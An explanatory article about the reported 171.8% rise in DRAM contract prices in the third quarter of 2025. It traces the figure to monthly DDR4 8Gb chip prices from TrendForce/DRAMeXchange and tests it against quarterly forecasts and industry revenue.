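# The 171.8% Rise in DRAM Contract Prices: TrendForce's Figure for the Third Quarter of 2025

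## What DRAM contract prices are

DRAM (dynamic random-access memory) is the working memory in computers, phones and servers. A contract price is what a memory maker and a large buyer agree on for a month or a quarter. In early November 2025 the Commercial Times, a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that DRAM contract prices were 171.8% higher in the third quarter of 2025 than in the third quarter of 2024. TweakTown's *DDR5 memory costs double as DRAM prices surge by 171.8%* reported the story in English, citing the newspaper. Two months later, Ngo (2026), in *Computer memory DRAM prices surge faster than gold*, repeated the figure and credited it to the market research firm TrendForce.

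The number appears to describe a single chip, the DDR4 8Gb (1Gx8), although it is worded as a figure for DRAM as a whole. The trade press uses this older PC part as a benchmark, and its monthly contract prices fit the number. The number is also too old to indicate current prices. Financial News' *Soaring Prices for Legacy DRAM* (2025) put the chip at $6.30 in September 2025, and TrendForce (2026) listed it at $27.50 on 30 October 2026, more than four times as much.

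TrendForce, based in Taipei, sells market data, forecasts and consulting on memory, displays and other technology industries. Its memory price division, DRAMeXchange, dates from 2000, according to TrendForce's *About Us*. It sells price histories and monthly reports by subscription. Its client list includes the three largest memory makers, buyers such as HP, Lenovo and Microsoft, and banks such as Goldman Sachs.

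### The main types of DRAM

A DRAM chip stores each bit as an electric charge. The charge leaks, so the chip has to refresh it many times a second, and the chip loses its data when the power goes off. Files that must survive a shutdown are stored on other hardware, usually NAND flash, which has its own contract prices.

DDR4 and DDR5 are two generations of standard DRAM. DDR5 is newer and faster, but its modules do not fit DDR4 sockets, so a company selling a product that uses DDR4 cannot easily switch to DDR5 when DDR4 becomes scarce. The older chip can therefore become more expensive than the newer one. TrendForce found that DDR4 prices had passed DDR5 prices by about 4% in the third quarter of 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DRAM Fixed Transaction Price Surges for Fourth Consecutive Month in July*. By then the three big makers had begun announcing when they would stop making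 DDR4 for PCs and servers, according to TrendForce's *Transition Between DRAM Generations Drives Diverging 3Q25 Price Trends* (2025).

Server memory is mostly the same DDR4 or DDR5 on a different board. The common type, the RDIMM, has a chip that buffers signals so that one server can hold a lot of memory, and it usually has extra DRAM for correcting errors. Phones use low-power versions called mobile DRAM.

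High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is a stack of DRAM dies that sits right beside an AI processor and takes up more silicon per bit than standard DRAM. The industry calls all other DRAM "conventional DRAM", and TrendForce publishes one average for conventional DRAM and another that includes HBM. The two averages can differ noticeably. For the fourth quarter of 2026, TrendForce forecast that contract prices would rise 10–15% for conventional DRAM and 15–20% with HBM included, as Evertiq's *DRAM revenue jumps 24.5% as cloud giants keep ordering* (2026) reported.

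All these products are made from silicon wafers, and a wafer used for HBM cannot be used for DDR5. Makers allocate wafers to whichever product earns the most. In the second quarter of 2025, HBM3e, then a leading version of HBM, sold for more than four times the price of DDR5, according to TrendForce's *Tight DRAM Supply to Boost DDR5 Contract Prices* (2025). The same analysis forecast that DDR5 would become more profitable than HBM3e from early 2026, which might draw capacity back to DDR5. By May 2026 server modules had the better margins, though TrendForce's *Global Hi-Tech Industry Research Report* called the lead temporary.

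PC and phone memory is at a disadvantage in this competition. In September 2025, TrendForce's *DRAM Prices to Continue Rising in 4Q25, Server Demand Surges Ahead* described makers reserving their most advanced production mainly for HBM and high-end server DRAM, at the expense of PCs, phones and consumer devices. Orders from data centres can therefore raise the price of laptop memory that data centres don't buy.

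### Gigabits and gigabytes, chips and modules

Chip makers measure capacity in gigabits (Gb), while computer shops use gigabytes (GB). A byte is eight bits, so an 8Gb chip holds one gigabyte. The label "1Gx8" means the chip has about a billion addresses, each holding eight bits.

A module is a small circuit board that holds several chips and plugs into a computer. Eight DDR4 8Gb chips make an 8GB module. The names 8Gb and 8GB differ only in the capital B, but in TrendForce's table of 30 October 2026 the DDR4 8Gb chip averaged $27.50 and the 8GB laptop module averaged $170.

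A module can cost more or less than eight chips bought separately. Eight chips at $27.50 cost $220, well above the $170 module. Three years earlier, the module cost more. *Average fixed transaction DRAM price in Sept bottoms out at $1.30* (Choi, 2023) gives an average of $12.50 for the 8GB DDR4 module in the third quarter of 2023, when eight chips at the September price would have cost $10.40. The two prices also change at different rates. In the October 2026 table, the module was up 14.87% on the previous update and the chip 5.77%. This matters for the 171.8% figure because PC makers negotiate largely over modules, and the prices they pay may not change by the same percentage as the price of the loose chip.

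### Who sells to whom

Samsung and SK hynix of South Korea and Micron of the United States make most of the world's DRAM. In the third quarter of 2026, Samsung had 37.8% of DRAM revenue, SK hynix 28.7% and Micron 20.6%, according to TrendForce data reported by Evertiq. The Taiwanese companies Nanya, Winbond and PSMC are far smaller and concentrate on older types of DRAM, which the three largest companies have been moving away from. China's CXMT also competes in phone and server memory. Its server revenue passed its mobile revenue for the first time in the second quarter of 2026, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis-3Q26*.

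The large buyers are cloud providers such as Microsoft and Google, PC makers, and phone makers. The price they negotiate directly with the memory makers is the contract price, which Korean reports call the fixed transaction price. Each buyer's price depends on its volume, its relationship with the maker, and the state of the market, and the parties keep the terms confidential. TrendForce's October 2026 entry for the DDR4 8Gb chip ranged from $25 to $36.

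A quarter's DRAM contract price is an average over separate deals between buyers and suppliers, and it is not final until the late deals close. At the start of January 2025, PC makers were commonly asking for a 10% cut on the previous quarter, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin_20250108* (2025). Most of them did not finish their first-quarter module talks until February, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Contract Price Feb. 2025* (2025). By October, PC makers were hurrying to order before prices rose further. TrendForce's *DRAM Contract Price Oct. 2025* (2025) described SK hynix settling quickly, Samsung holding out for bigger increases and Micron prolonging its talks. Some early deals had closed at rises of 20–25%, while TrendForce had raised its projection for the whole quarter to 25–30%.

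Smaller buyers use the spot market, where chips are sold for immediate delivery. Distributors, brokers and module makers do much of the trading, although memory makers and computer manufacturers also take part, according to DRAMeXchange's *Price Information Center*. DRAMeXchange updates its main spot prices three times a day, most of its contract prices once a month and its mobile DRAM contract prices once a quarter. Spot and contract prices can diverge for months because the customers differ. TrendForce has explained that spot trading mainly reflects demand for consumer electronics, so a rush of orders from cloud providers may have little effect on spot prices at first.

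Consumers pay a third price, the retail price of a finished module sold by a module brand through a shop. Tom's Hardware's *DRAM prices skyrocket 171% year-over-year, outpacing the rate of gold price increases* cited a 32GB Corsair DDR5 kit that cost $91 in July 2025 and $183 when the article appeared. The kit's price doubled in about four months, but the 171.8% figure covers a different product, market and period.

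Contract terms have changed since 2025, which complicates comparisons with later prices. Micron stated in its filing for fiscal 2025 (reproduced in edgar.tools' *Revenue and Customer Contract Liabilities*) that substantially all its contracts were short-term, at fixed, negotiated prices. Longer agreements usually ran for a year with a price review each quarter, according to Wccftech. As the shortage deepened, Samsung and SK hynix moved towards shorter contracts and "post-settlement" terms, under which the price can still change after delivery, Tom's Hardware reported.

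Contract terms then lengthened again. In June 2026 Micron disclosed 16 five-year agreements, each with a price floor and a ceiling near that spring's market price, according to Fortune (2026). TrendForce estimated that such ceilings covered nearly half of industry purchase volumes by late 2026, according to Evertiq. Few such limits applied to contract prices in the third quarter of 2025.

### Why contract prices move in steps

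When two companies fix a price for a quarter, it doesn't change until the quarter ends, so monthly prices often move in steps. Jeong's *D-RAM and NAND Flash August Fixed Transaction Prices 'Stable'* shows this pattern for the DDR4 8Gb chip in 2021. The price rose 5% in January, 26.67% in April and 7.89% in July, and did not change in the other months through August. The August price of $4.10 implies a price of about $3.00 throughout the first quarter and $3.80 throughout the second.

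Flat months in such a series are weak evidence about demand. In September 2023 the chip stayed at $1.30, which Choi attributed to buyers and makers having finished their third-quarter talks in July and August. That left few new deals for a survey to record.

Contract prices usually move in steps, but this pattern can break down when supply is short. In 2025, the price of the same chip rose by more than 20% in each of the four months from April to July, according to The Asia Business Daily.

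### Reading the percentages

A 171.8% rise adds 1.718 times the old price, so the new price is 2.718 times the old one. A chip that cost $2.00 would cost about $5.44. A common mistake is to multiply by 1.718, which gives $3.44. The price would have to fall by about 63% to get from $5.44 back to $2.00, because a fall is measured against the higher price.

A year-over-year change compares a quarter with the same quarter a year earlier. A quarter-over-quarter change compares it with the quarter just before. Four quarterly changes make up one yearly change, but they multiply and do not add:

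1 + yearly change = (1 + q₁) × (1 + q₂) × (1 + q₃) × (1 + q₄)

Each q is one quarter's change as a decimal, so 10% is 0.10. Four successive quarterly rises of 28.4% compound to a yearly rise of 171.8%, which is more than their sum of 113.6%.

The two measures can also give opposite impressions of the same market. The prices below are invented.

| Quarter | Chip A | Chip B |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter, year 1 | $1.00 | $2.00 |
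| Fourth quarter, year 1 | $1.00 | $1.60 |
| First quarter, year 2 | $1.80 | $1.30 |
| Second quarter, year 2 | $2.60 | $1.40 |
| Third quarter, year 2 | $2.70 | $2.10 |
| Latest year-over-year change | +170% | +5% |
| Latest quarter-over-quarter change | +4% | +50% |

Chip A's rise over the year would make the headline, but its price has almost stopped rising. Chip B's price has changed little over the year because a slump and a sharp recovery nearly cancel out, yet a company that has to buy Chip B next quarter has much more to worry about than one buying Chip A.

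The 171.8% rise is measured from the third quarter of 2024, when the price of the DDR4 8Gb chip was falling, and a low base makes the percentage increase larger. The price fell 17.07% in September 2024 alone, to $1.70, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DRAM Drops 17% in September... NAND Flash Also Falls by Double Digits*.

Because the underlying prices are monthly, "the third quarter" can mean either the average of July, August and September or the September price alone. The choice hardly matters when prices are stable, but the chip's price rose by half in July 2025 alone, and at that speed the two definitions give very different percentages.

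## How TrendForce surveys contract prices, and the monthly prices behind 171.8%

Contract prices are confidential, so DRAMeXchange collects them by survey. According to a brief description on its website, it gathers PC memory prices by asking PC makers about their purchases and memory makers about their sales. It updates the results once a month and publishes a high, a low and an average for each product, but not individual deals.

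Six of those monthly averages, all for the DDR4 8Gb chip, reproduce the 171.8% figure to one decimal place. Three are from 2024 and three from 2025. That TrendForce's figure comes from these prices is a strong inference from the arithmetic, not something TrendForce states.

### Separate surveys for PCs, servers and phones

The PC survey covers only part of the DRAM market. DRAMeXchange runs separate monthly surveys for server modules and for specialty DRAM, which it also calls consumer DRAM. Specialty DRAM goes into products such as televisions and routers. For mobile DRAM, DRAMeXchange runs a quarterly survey that asks for makers' "table price", which sounds more like a list price than the price agreed in a particular deal. It sells server prices in one package and mobile prices in another, according to its *Membership* page.

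The surveys can show quite different price changes for the same month. In April 2021 the price of the DDR4 8Gb chip rose 26.67% while server memory rose 15–18%, according to Jeong. A single percentage for "DRAM contract prices" therefore either combines several price lists or comes from one line of one list. DRAMeXchange calculates a combined index, the DXI, from the prices and output of mainstream chips, but this is a daily index that it lists separately from its contract prices.

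Contract prices are also harder to observe than spot prices. DRAMeXchange has its own trading department and takes its spot prices for mainstream chips mainly from actual transactions, but for contract prices it relies on what buyers and makers tell it. Buyers have some reason to report low prices and makers to report high ones, because DRAMeXchange offers its averages as a market reference, which can affect the next round of talks. Asking both sides should limit the problem, but DRAMeXchange does not explain what it does when their answers disagree.

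### What DRAMeXchange does not disclose

DRAMeXchange's description of the PC survey leaves out how many companies answer, which ones, how it weights their answers, and whether it revises old prices. It gives slightly more detail about solid-state drives for PCs. It mentions quarterly talks between drive suppliers and "top tier" computer makers, and it collects prices in the first month of the quarter.

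The published prices give some clues about the weighting. In August 2016, DRAMeXchange reported a low of $13, a high of $14 and an average of $13.50 for 4GB modules, according to TrendForce's *Strong Stock-Up Demand Pushed Prices of 4GB DRAM Modules to a High* (2016). That average is the exact midpoint of the range. In October 2026, the DDR4 8Gb chip had a low of $25 and a high of $36, but its average was $27.50, which is $3 below the midpoint. So DRAMeXchange does not simply take the midpoint, at least not any more. Perhaps most buyers paid prices near the bottom of the range. Or perhaps a few very large buyers got the low prices and DRAMeXchange gave them more weight, in which case the average describes the price of a typical chip rather than a typical deal.

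The gap between the high and low prices also indicates how close a particular buyer's price is likely to be to the average. In August 2021, 8GB DDR4 modules sold for between $34.40 and $35.20, according to *DRAM and NAND prices remain stable in August* (Lee, 2021). The high was only about 2% above the low, so nearly everyone paid close to the average. In October 2026, the high for the 8Gb chip was 44% above the low. News reports of the chip's price in the third quarter of 2025 generally quote only the average, but the range was probably wide because prices were rising quickly and buyers were signing contracts at different times.

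Old deals can also lower the average, as the 2016 example shows. Some PC makers still paid the $13 low that August because of deals made with suppliers in earlier quarters. The high rose 3.7% from the previous month, while the average rose only 2%. So in a rising market, a company that negotiates a new contract can expect to pay more than the published average.

In late 2024 a Chinese maker was selling 8Gb DDR4 chips at about $1, around half the market price, according to a BusinessKorea report cited in TrendForce's *Conventional DRAM Prices Plunge Amid Oversupply, Raising Concerns for Taiwanese Firms* (2024). DRAMeXchange does not say whether its averages include such sales. If they leave out many cheap chips from 2024, they overstate what buyers were paying then and understate the rise that followed.

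The averages may also be less exact than they look. Every monthly average for the 8Gb chip from July 2024 to October 2025 is a multiple of five cents. An average of many deals would rarely come out that way, so DRAMeXchange probably rounds it, or very few deals determine it. If DRAMeXchange rounds to the nearest five cents, the true rise between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025 could be anywhere from about 167% to 177%, not necessarily 171.8%.

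There is no sign that DRAMeXchange revised the relevant prices. On 30 September 2024, The Asia Business Daily reported a 17.07% fall for that month, and it gave the same percentage in July 2025. TrendForce's December 2024 article also gives a July price that agrees with what the press reported in September.

As a result, outsiders can't test whether the prices are representative. They can easily test whether the prices are consistent with one another, because news reports usually give both the month's price and the change from the month before. DRAMeXchange's paying Silver members can download monthly contract prices from 2017 onwards and chart them by month, quarter or year, but these are also averages, not the prices of individual deals. TrendForce's free summaries of its monthly contract reports mostly describe the direction of the market. The summary of *DRAM Contract Price Sep. 2025*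 (2025), for example, describes rising PC prices without giving the price of any chip.

### The six monthly prices

Press reports supply the chip's average price for each month of the two quarters.

| Month | 2024 | 2025 | Year-over-year rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | $2.10 | $3.90 | 85.7% |
| August | $2.05 | $5.70 | 178.0% |
| September | $1.70 | $6.30 | 270.6% |
| Average of the three months | $1.95 | $5.30 | 171.8% |

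The prices for 2024 are well supported. TrendForce's December article gives $2.10 for July. Daum's *DRAM prices drop as expectation of upcycle dissipates* (2024), a Korea JoongAng Daily story, gives $2.05 for August and a fall of 2.38%, which matches the July price. The story calls the product "8GB", but it must mean the 8Gb chip, because an 8GB module cost several times as much. The September price of $1.70 is 17.07% below $2.05, as The Asia Business Daily reported.

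The July and September 2025 prices are equally well supported. The Asia Business Daily reported $3.90 for July, and Financial News reported an 11.1% rise from $6.30 in September to $7.00 in October.

The August price is the least certain of the monthly prices. The Asia Business Daily (2025), in an article about spot prices in late September, put DDR4 at $1.35 at the beginning of January and $5.70 in August, but did not specify whether these were spot or contract prices. The January price matches the chip's contract price at the time, which suggests that the August price is a contract price too.

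This can be checked against Financial News, which reported that the contract price had risen by at least 10% in each of the seven months from April to October. On that basis, the August price was at least $4.29, which is 10% above July's $3.90, and at most about $5.73, because September's $6.30 had to be at least 10% higher than August's price. A price of $5.70 is just within that range and implies rises of 46% in August and 10.5% in September.

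### Working out 171.8%

The calculation takes a simple average of the three months in each year and divides one by the other:

Third quarter of 2024: ($2.10 + $2.05 + $1.70) / 3 = $1.95

Third quarter of 2025: ($3.90 + $5.70 + $6.30) / 3 = $5.30

$5.30 / $1.95 = 2.718, a rise of 171.8%

The result is sensitive to the August price. Any price between $4.29 and $5.73 is consistent with the Financial News report, and that range gives yearly rises from about 148% to 172%. With the other five prices fixed, only $5.70 gives 171.8%; $5.69 gives 171.6% and $5.71 gives 172.0%. The Asia Business Daily published the $5.70 price about six weeks before the 171.8% figure appeared in English, so nobody could have derived the price from that figure.

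The match is less likely to be a coincidence because it didn't take much searching. Trying enough products and definitions of "the third quarter" would eventually produce almost any percentage, but this calculation uses the DRAM chip that the press quotes most often and the most obvious definition of a quarterly price. DRAMeXchange's charts can show contract prices by quarter, so a journalist with a subscription might have found the two averages there.

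For the same chip, the September price alone gives a rise of 270.6%, and averaging the three monthly percentages instead of the prices gives 178.1%. Tom's Hardware described the 171.8% as the rise "as of Q3 2025", which could mean the whole quarter or the end of it. If the figure does describe this chip, the phrase has to mean the whole quarter.

The most obvious alternatives to the chip don't match the 171.8% figure. A 16Gb DDR5 chip had a contract price of $4.65 in July 2024, so a 171.8% rise would have taken it to about $12.60. Even on the spot market, it cost only $6.93 in late September 2025. An average for all PC memory is also a poor match, because TrendForce's *DRAM Contract Price Aug. 2025* (2025) put the rise in PC contract prices at only 8–13% from the previous quarter.

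The original source of the number would be better evidence than any of this. TweakTown's headline applied the figure to "DRAM prices", and Tom's Hardware applied it to "DRAM contract prices". The Commercial Times may have named the product in its original article, or TrendForce may have supplied the percentage with a label that later reports dropped. Either the article or the label would settle which product the figure describes. For now, the case for the DDR4 8Gb chip is that its prices fit the figure exactly and the most obvious alternatives are far off.

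### Three very different months

The average contract price was about 86% higher in July 2025 than in July 2024, 178% higher in August and 271% higher in September, so no single month matched the 171.8% rise reported for the quarter. A PC maker that agreed on a price in July paid much less for the same chip than one that waited until September.

The choice of month usually matters less, because contract prices tend to change at the start of a quarter and then hold steady. If the third quarter of 2025 had followed that pattern, the yearly rise would have stayed close to July's 86%, apart from the effect of falling prices in 2024.

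The talks took longer in 2025 than in 2024. TrendForce's *DRAM Contract Price Jul. 2025* (2025) reported that some suppliers and PC makers settled in July, while others planned to continue negotiating in August. The late deals were much more expensive. In 2024, suppliers and PC makers settled most of their third-quarter contracts in the second half of July, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Contract Price Jul. 2024* (2024). TrendForce's *DRAM Contract Price Aug. 2024* (2024) reported that Samsung and SK hynix had finished by late July.

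If most buyers had already agreed their terms for the quarter, the 17% price fall in September 2024 probably came from a fairly small number of later deals. Yet a simple average gives September the same weight as July.

Weighting the average by volume could give a noticeably different figure. Suppose, for illustration, that buyers in both years contracted for half of the quarter's volume in July, 30% in August and 20% in September. The average price would then be about $2.01 in 2024 and $4.92 in 2025, a rise of 145%. Nobody outside the industry knows the real proportions, and they may have differed between the two years, especially as TrendForce described DDR4 in July 2025 as selling at higher prices but in lower volumes.

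In September 2025 TrendForce said that DDR4 prices had roughly doubled in the third quarter, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DRAM Prices to Rise Up to 18%*. The average price of the 8Gb chip rose more than that, by about 150%, from $2.12 in the second quarter to $5.30 in the third. TrendForce's wording may be loose, or its description may include DDR4 modules and other chips whose prices rose less. If it includes them, the 171.8% figure overstates the rise even for DDR4 as a whole.

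### How much of the rise comes from a low starting point

The comparison quarter, the third quarter of 2024, came near the start of a slump. The chip's price rose from October 2023, stayed near $2.10 from May to July 2024, and began to fall in August. In the Daum story, TrendForce attributed the weakness to excess smartphone stocks in China and to laptop buyers who were waiting for new AI-powered PCs. KB Securities, a Korean brokerage, pointed out that PC and phone makers had been building up their memory stocks since the third quarter of 2023, so they could buy cautiously. By December, Chinese memory makers' low prices were adding to the pressure, and the chip was at $1.35 in TrendForce's data, down 35.7% since July. DDR5 fell less, by 16.1%.

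The table shows the price falling and then rising. The prices for October 2024 and April 2025, and the percentages for August and September 2025, are calculated from the neighbouring months.

| Month | Average contract price | Change from previous month |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | $1.70 | −17.07% |
| October 2024 | $1.70 | 0% |
| November 2024 | $1.35 | −20.59% |
| December 2024 to March 2025 | $1.35 | 0% |
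| April 2025 | $1.65 | +22.22% |
| May 2025 | $2.10 | +27.27% |
| June 2025 | $2.60 | +23.81% |
| July 2025 | $3.90 | +50.00% |
| August 2025 | $5.70 | +46.15% |
| September 2025 | $6.30 | +10.53% |

The May price comes from The Asia Business Daily's *DRAM Fixed Transaction Price Soars 27% in May*, and the June price from a report by The Asia Business Daily (2025) a month later. The English version of the newspaper's July report says the price stayed flat for four months "until December 2024", which can't be right, because the price fell by a fifth in November. The price must still have been $1.35 in March, since it reached $2.10 after rising 22.22% in April and 27.27% in May.

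In May 2025 the price rose by more than a quarter, but that only brought it back to about where it had been in May 2024, so the year-over-year change was roughly zero. By September the year-over-year change was 271%. Nearly all of the yearly rise in the headline figure therefore happened between June and September 2025, and the increases in April and May only made up for the earlier fall.

The low base explains only a small part of the 171.8% rise. If the price had stayed at $2.10 throughout the third quarter of 2024, the yearly rise would still have been 152%, so the falls in August and September 2024 added only about 19 percentage points. The further fall, from $1.70 to $1.35, came after that quarter and did not affect the yearly figure. From the $1.35 low to the third-quarter 2025 average of $5.30, the price rose 293%.

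The base matters much more for the September figure. Between August and September 2025 the price rose by only 10.5%, but the year-over-year rise jumped from 178% to 271%. If the price had stayed at $2.05 from August to September 2024, the yearly rise in September 2025 would have been 207%. So about two-thirds of the jump came from the price drop between those two months in 2024, and the rest came from the 2025 increase. Someone watching only the yearly percentages would have thought the market was speeding up in September, when the monthly increases had slowed sharply.

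The same thing can happen when prices don't move. If the chip had stayed at $6.30 after September 2025, its year-over-year rise would have gone from 271% in October to 367% in November, because the price had dropped from $1.70 in October 2024 to $1.35 in November 2024.

### Comparison with 2021 and earlier

The price in the third quarter of 2025 looks less extreme when compared with 2021. Woo reported in *September DRAM Prices Steady* that the chip cost $4.10 in July, August and September 2021. The average of $5.30 in the third quarter of 2025 was about 29% higher, or 6.6% a year over four years. In July 2025, the price was 86% above its level a year earlier but still 5% below its level in July 2021.

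According to Choi, the price fell from $4.10 in September 2021 to $2.88 in July 2022, $1.81 in early 2023 and $1.30 in September 2023. It then partly recovered, averaging $1.95 in the third quarter of 2024, which was 50% above the 2023 low but less than half the September 2021 price. The average for the third quarter of 2025 was about four times the 2023 low.

The 2021 price of $4.10 is also a problematic baseline because it was high for the time. The chip's price had risen by a combined 44% in January, April and July of that year. Comparing 2025 with 2021 therefore makes the rise look small, and the low price in late 2024 has the opposite effect.

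The September 2025 price of $6.30 was still below the level of December 2018, when the chip last cost more than $7, according to Financial News. Notebookcheck (2026) reported a price of $25 for August 2026, about 8.6 times the price in June 2016, when TrendForce began the series. That implies a starting price of roughly $2.90. The 2024 average of $1.95 was about a third below that starting price, and the average for the third quarter of 2025 was about 80% above it.

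## What happened to DRAM prices as a whole in the same year

DRAM prices as a whole rose much less than 171.8% between the third quarters of 2024 and 2025, and only DDR4 came close to that figure. TrendForce's quarterly forecasts imply that conventional DRAM prices ended that period within about 11% of where they started, or as much as 42% higher under more generous assumptions. Industry revenue implies that the average price of all DRAM, including HBM, rose by at most about 53%.

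### Compounding the quarterly changes

A 171.8% rise over four quarters requires an average rise of 28.4% a quarter. Increases of that size are rare. One of the few in this period was for LPDDR4X, an older low-power DRAM for cheaper phones. TrendForce's *DDR4 and LPDDR4 Supply Tightens Sharply in 2H25* (2025) forecast that its price would rise 38–43% in the third quarter of 2025 and described this as the largest single-quarter increase in nearly a decade.

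The table below shows TrendForce's figures for each type of DRAM. The last column compounds the low ends of the four ranges, then the high ends, with "mostly flat" counted as no change.

| | Q4 2024 | Q1 2025 | Q2 2025 | Q3 2025 | Whole year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional DRAM | 0 to +5% | −13 to −8% | −5 to 0% | +10 to +15% | −9 to +11% |
| All DRAM, including HBM | +8 to +13% | −5 to 0% | +3 to +8% | +15 to +20% | +22 to +46% |
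| PC DRAM | 0% | −13 to −8% | 0% | +8 to +13% | −6 to +4% |
| Server DRAM | 0 to +5% | −10 to −5% | 0% | +3 to +8% | −7 to +8% |
| Mobile: LPDDR4X | −10 to −5% | −13 to −8% | −5 to 0% | +38 to +43% | +3 to +25% |
| Mobile: LPDDR5X | 0% | −8 to −3% | 0 to +5% | +10 to +15% | +1 to +17% |
| Consumer DDR4 | 0% | −15 to −10% | 0 to +5% | +85 to +90% | +57 to +80% |

For conventional DRAM, the lowest result is 1.00 × 0.87 × 0.95 × 1.10 = 0.909, a fall of 9%. The highest is 1.05 × 0.92 × 1.00 × 1.15 = 1.111, a rise of 11%.

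Every quarterly figure in the table is a forecast except the 8–13% rise for PC DRAM in the third quarter of 2025, which TrendForce reported at the end of August. The forecasts for the first three quarters come from TrendForce's *Buyers Focus on Inventory Reduction* (2024), *Passive Buyer Strategies Drive DRAM Contract Prices Down Across the Board* (2024) and *Downstream Inventory Reduction Eases DRAM Price Decline in 2Q25* (2025). For the third quarter of 2025, the mobile and consumer figures are TrendForce's August revisions. In July it had expected increases of only 23–28% for LPDDR4X and 40–45% for consumer DDR4.

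Graphics DRAM is missing from the table because TrendForce forecast "strong gains" for the third quarter but gave no percentage. If earlier forecasts were right, GDDR6, the older graphics type, started the quarter about 8–17% below its price a year earlier. Its price would then have had to roughly triple in three months to be up 171.8% year over year.

### How far off the forecasts were

TrendForce was wrong about the direction of prices in two of the four quarters. It expected conventional DRAM prices to rise slightly or stay flat in the fourth quarter of 2024, but most contract prices fell, according to its *Server DRAM and HBM Continue to Drive Growth* (2025). Server DDR5 was the main exception, because large American cloud providers were buying more high-capacity modules. TrendForce then expected prices to fall slightly or stay flat in the second quarter of 2025, but most contract prices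 rose, according to its *2Q25 DRAM Revenue Jumps 17.1%, SK hynix Expands Market Share* (2025).

These errors partly cancel out, but the second may have been larger. In June 2025, DRAMeXchange's *Rising Demand and EOL Plans from Suppliers Drive Strong DDR4 Contract Price* (2025) raised the forecast for second-quarter price increases from 5–10% to 18–23% for server DDR4 and from 3–8% to 13–18% for PC DDR4. It gave no new figure for conventional DRAM as a whole.

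If the forecast for all conventional DRAM had been too low by 13 percentage points, as it was for server DDR4, the yearly change would be between +3% and +26%. This assumption is generous, since DDR4 prices were rising faster than DDR5 prices. Doubling the top of the third-quarter forecast as well, from 15% to 30%, brings the maximum to +42%. For the yearly rise to reach 171.8% with the other three quarters at the top of their original ranges, conventional DRAM prices would have had to rise by 145% in the second quarter.

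Server DRAM contract prices rose a cumulative 64% over the second half of 2025, according to a retrospective figure in TrendForce's *South Korea’s DRAM Prices Reportedly Soar 12.5-Fold* (2026). Even if the entire increase had come in the third quarter, the rise in server DRAM prices for the year would still have been far below 171.8%.

### DDR4 and DDR5

DDR4 and DDR5 prices moved together at first. Evertiq's *Slowing demand growth constraints Q4 memory price increases* reproduced a TrendForce table showing that PC DDR4 and PC DDR5 prices both rose 8–13% in the third quarter of 2024. For the fourth quarter, TrendForce expected both to be mostly flat, server DDR5 to rise 3–8%, and server DDR4 to be flat.

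TrendForce expected DDR4 prices to fall faster than DDR5 prices in early 2025, because Chinese makers were increasing DDR4 production and cheap chips were flooding the spot market. But for the third quarter, it described the quarterly increase in PC DRAM prices as moderate for DDR5 and substantial for DDR4.

TrendForce's public releases don't give a separate percentage for PC DDR4 in every quarter, but a rough upper estimate of its yearly rise is possible. Consumer DDR4 prices nearly doubled in the third quarter, according to DRAMeXchange's *DRAM Prices to Continue Rising in 4Q25* (2025). Assuming no fall over the winter, the 18% rise in PC DDR4 contract prices in the second quarter, followed by a full doubling in the third, would make the yearly rise 136%. An 8% fall in the first quarter, the smallest in TrendForce's range for PC memory, would reduce that to 117%.

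Consumer DDR4 is the only category in the table that could plausibly have reached 171.8%. It would have needed a rise of roughly 59–73% in the second quarter of 2025, for which TrendForce had forecast 0–5% in March. But the June 2025 summary for specialty DRAM in TrendForce's research report list described a buying spree that had pushed up contract prices sharply, especially for 8Gb and 16Gb DDR4. The makers of televisions and other devices that use this memory place smaller orders and have little bargaining power, so even if the headline figure described consumer DDR4, it would not describe DRAM in general.

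### Checking the figure against revenue

Revenue is the number of bits sold multiplied by the average price per bit. Revenue totals can therefore be used to check the price rise without relying on TrendForce's price forecasts, although TrendForce also compiles those totals.

DRAM makers' revenue was $26.02 billion in the third quarter of 2024, according to DRAMeXchange's *Server DRAM and HBM Boost 3Q24 DRAM Industry Revenue by 13.6% QoQ* (2024). A year later it was $41.4 billion, according to TrendForce's *Global DRAM Revenue Jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025). That is a rise of 59.1%. If the average price had risen 171.8%, shipments would have changed by this factor:

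1.591 / 2.718 = 0.585

In other words, the industry would have had to sell about 41% fewer bits than a year earlier.

TrendForce reported that DRAM shipments grew strongly in the second quarter of 2025 and rose again in the third, when SK hynix, Samsung and Micron all sold more bits than in the previous quarter. Makers were also running down their stocks, which reached a two-year low, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Industry Analysis*.

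The 41% fall would therefore have had to happen in the two quarters before that. But revenue in the first quarter of 2025 was $27.01 billion, about 4% more than in the third quarter of 2024. With at least 41% fewer bits sold, the average price would have been at least 77% higher by then. Instead, weak demand for PCs, phones and consumer devices lowered the overall average price in the fourth quarter of 2024, according to TrendForce's *Server DRAM and HBM Contributed to 9% QoQ Increase* (2025). In the next quarter, conventional contract prices fell and makers shipped less HBM, according to TrendForce's *DRAM Revenue Drops 5.5% in the First Quarter of 2025* (2025).

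The quarterly revenue figures also put an upper limit on the actual price rise. Revenue rose 17.1% in the second quarter of 2025 and 30.9% in the third, which compounds to 53%. Shipments grew in both quarters, so the average price must have risen by less than revenue. It had not risen in the previous two quarters, so the average price of DRAM rose by less than 53% over the year, and probably by much less.

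TrendForce doesn't give a percentage for full-year shipment growth. The revenue totals imply a price rise of 45% if shipments grew by 10%, or 33% if they grew by 20%. The compounded forecasts for all DRAM, which give price rises of 22–46%, would fit shipment growth of between 9% and 31%.

### A probable change in what TrendForce counts

The two revenue totals may not cover the same companies. In the third quarter of 2024, companies other than Samsung, SK hynix, Micron and the three Taiwanese makers accounted for less than $0.2 billion of the $26.02 billion total. (Nanya's and PSMC's revenues for that quarter are calculated from their later percentage changes.) For the third quarter of 2025, the table in Evertiq's *Global DRAM revenue jumps 30.9% in 3Q25* (2025) lists $2.6 billion under "Others".

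The other makers are unlikely to have grown more than tenfold in a year. TrendForce probably began to count more companies in the first quarter of 2025, when the other makers' revenue rose to about $1.2 billion from less than $0.2 billion the quarter before, even though total revenue fell. China's CXMT is the obvious candidate for an added company. TrendForce's *DRAM Market Bulletin* (2025) called it the fourth-largest DRAM maker in August 2025, yet the revenue table ranks Nanya fourth and does not list CXMT separately.

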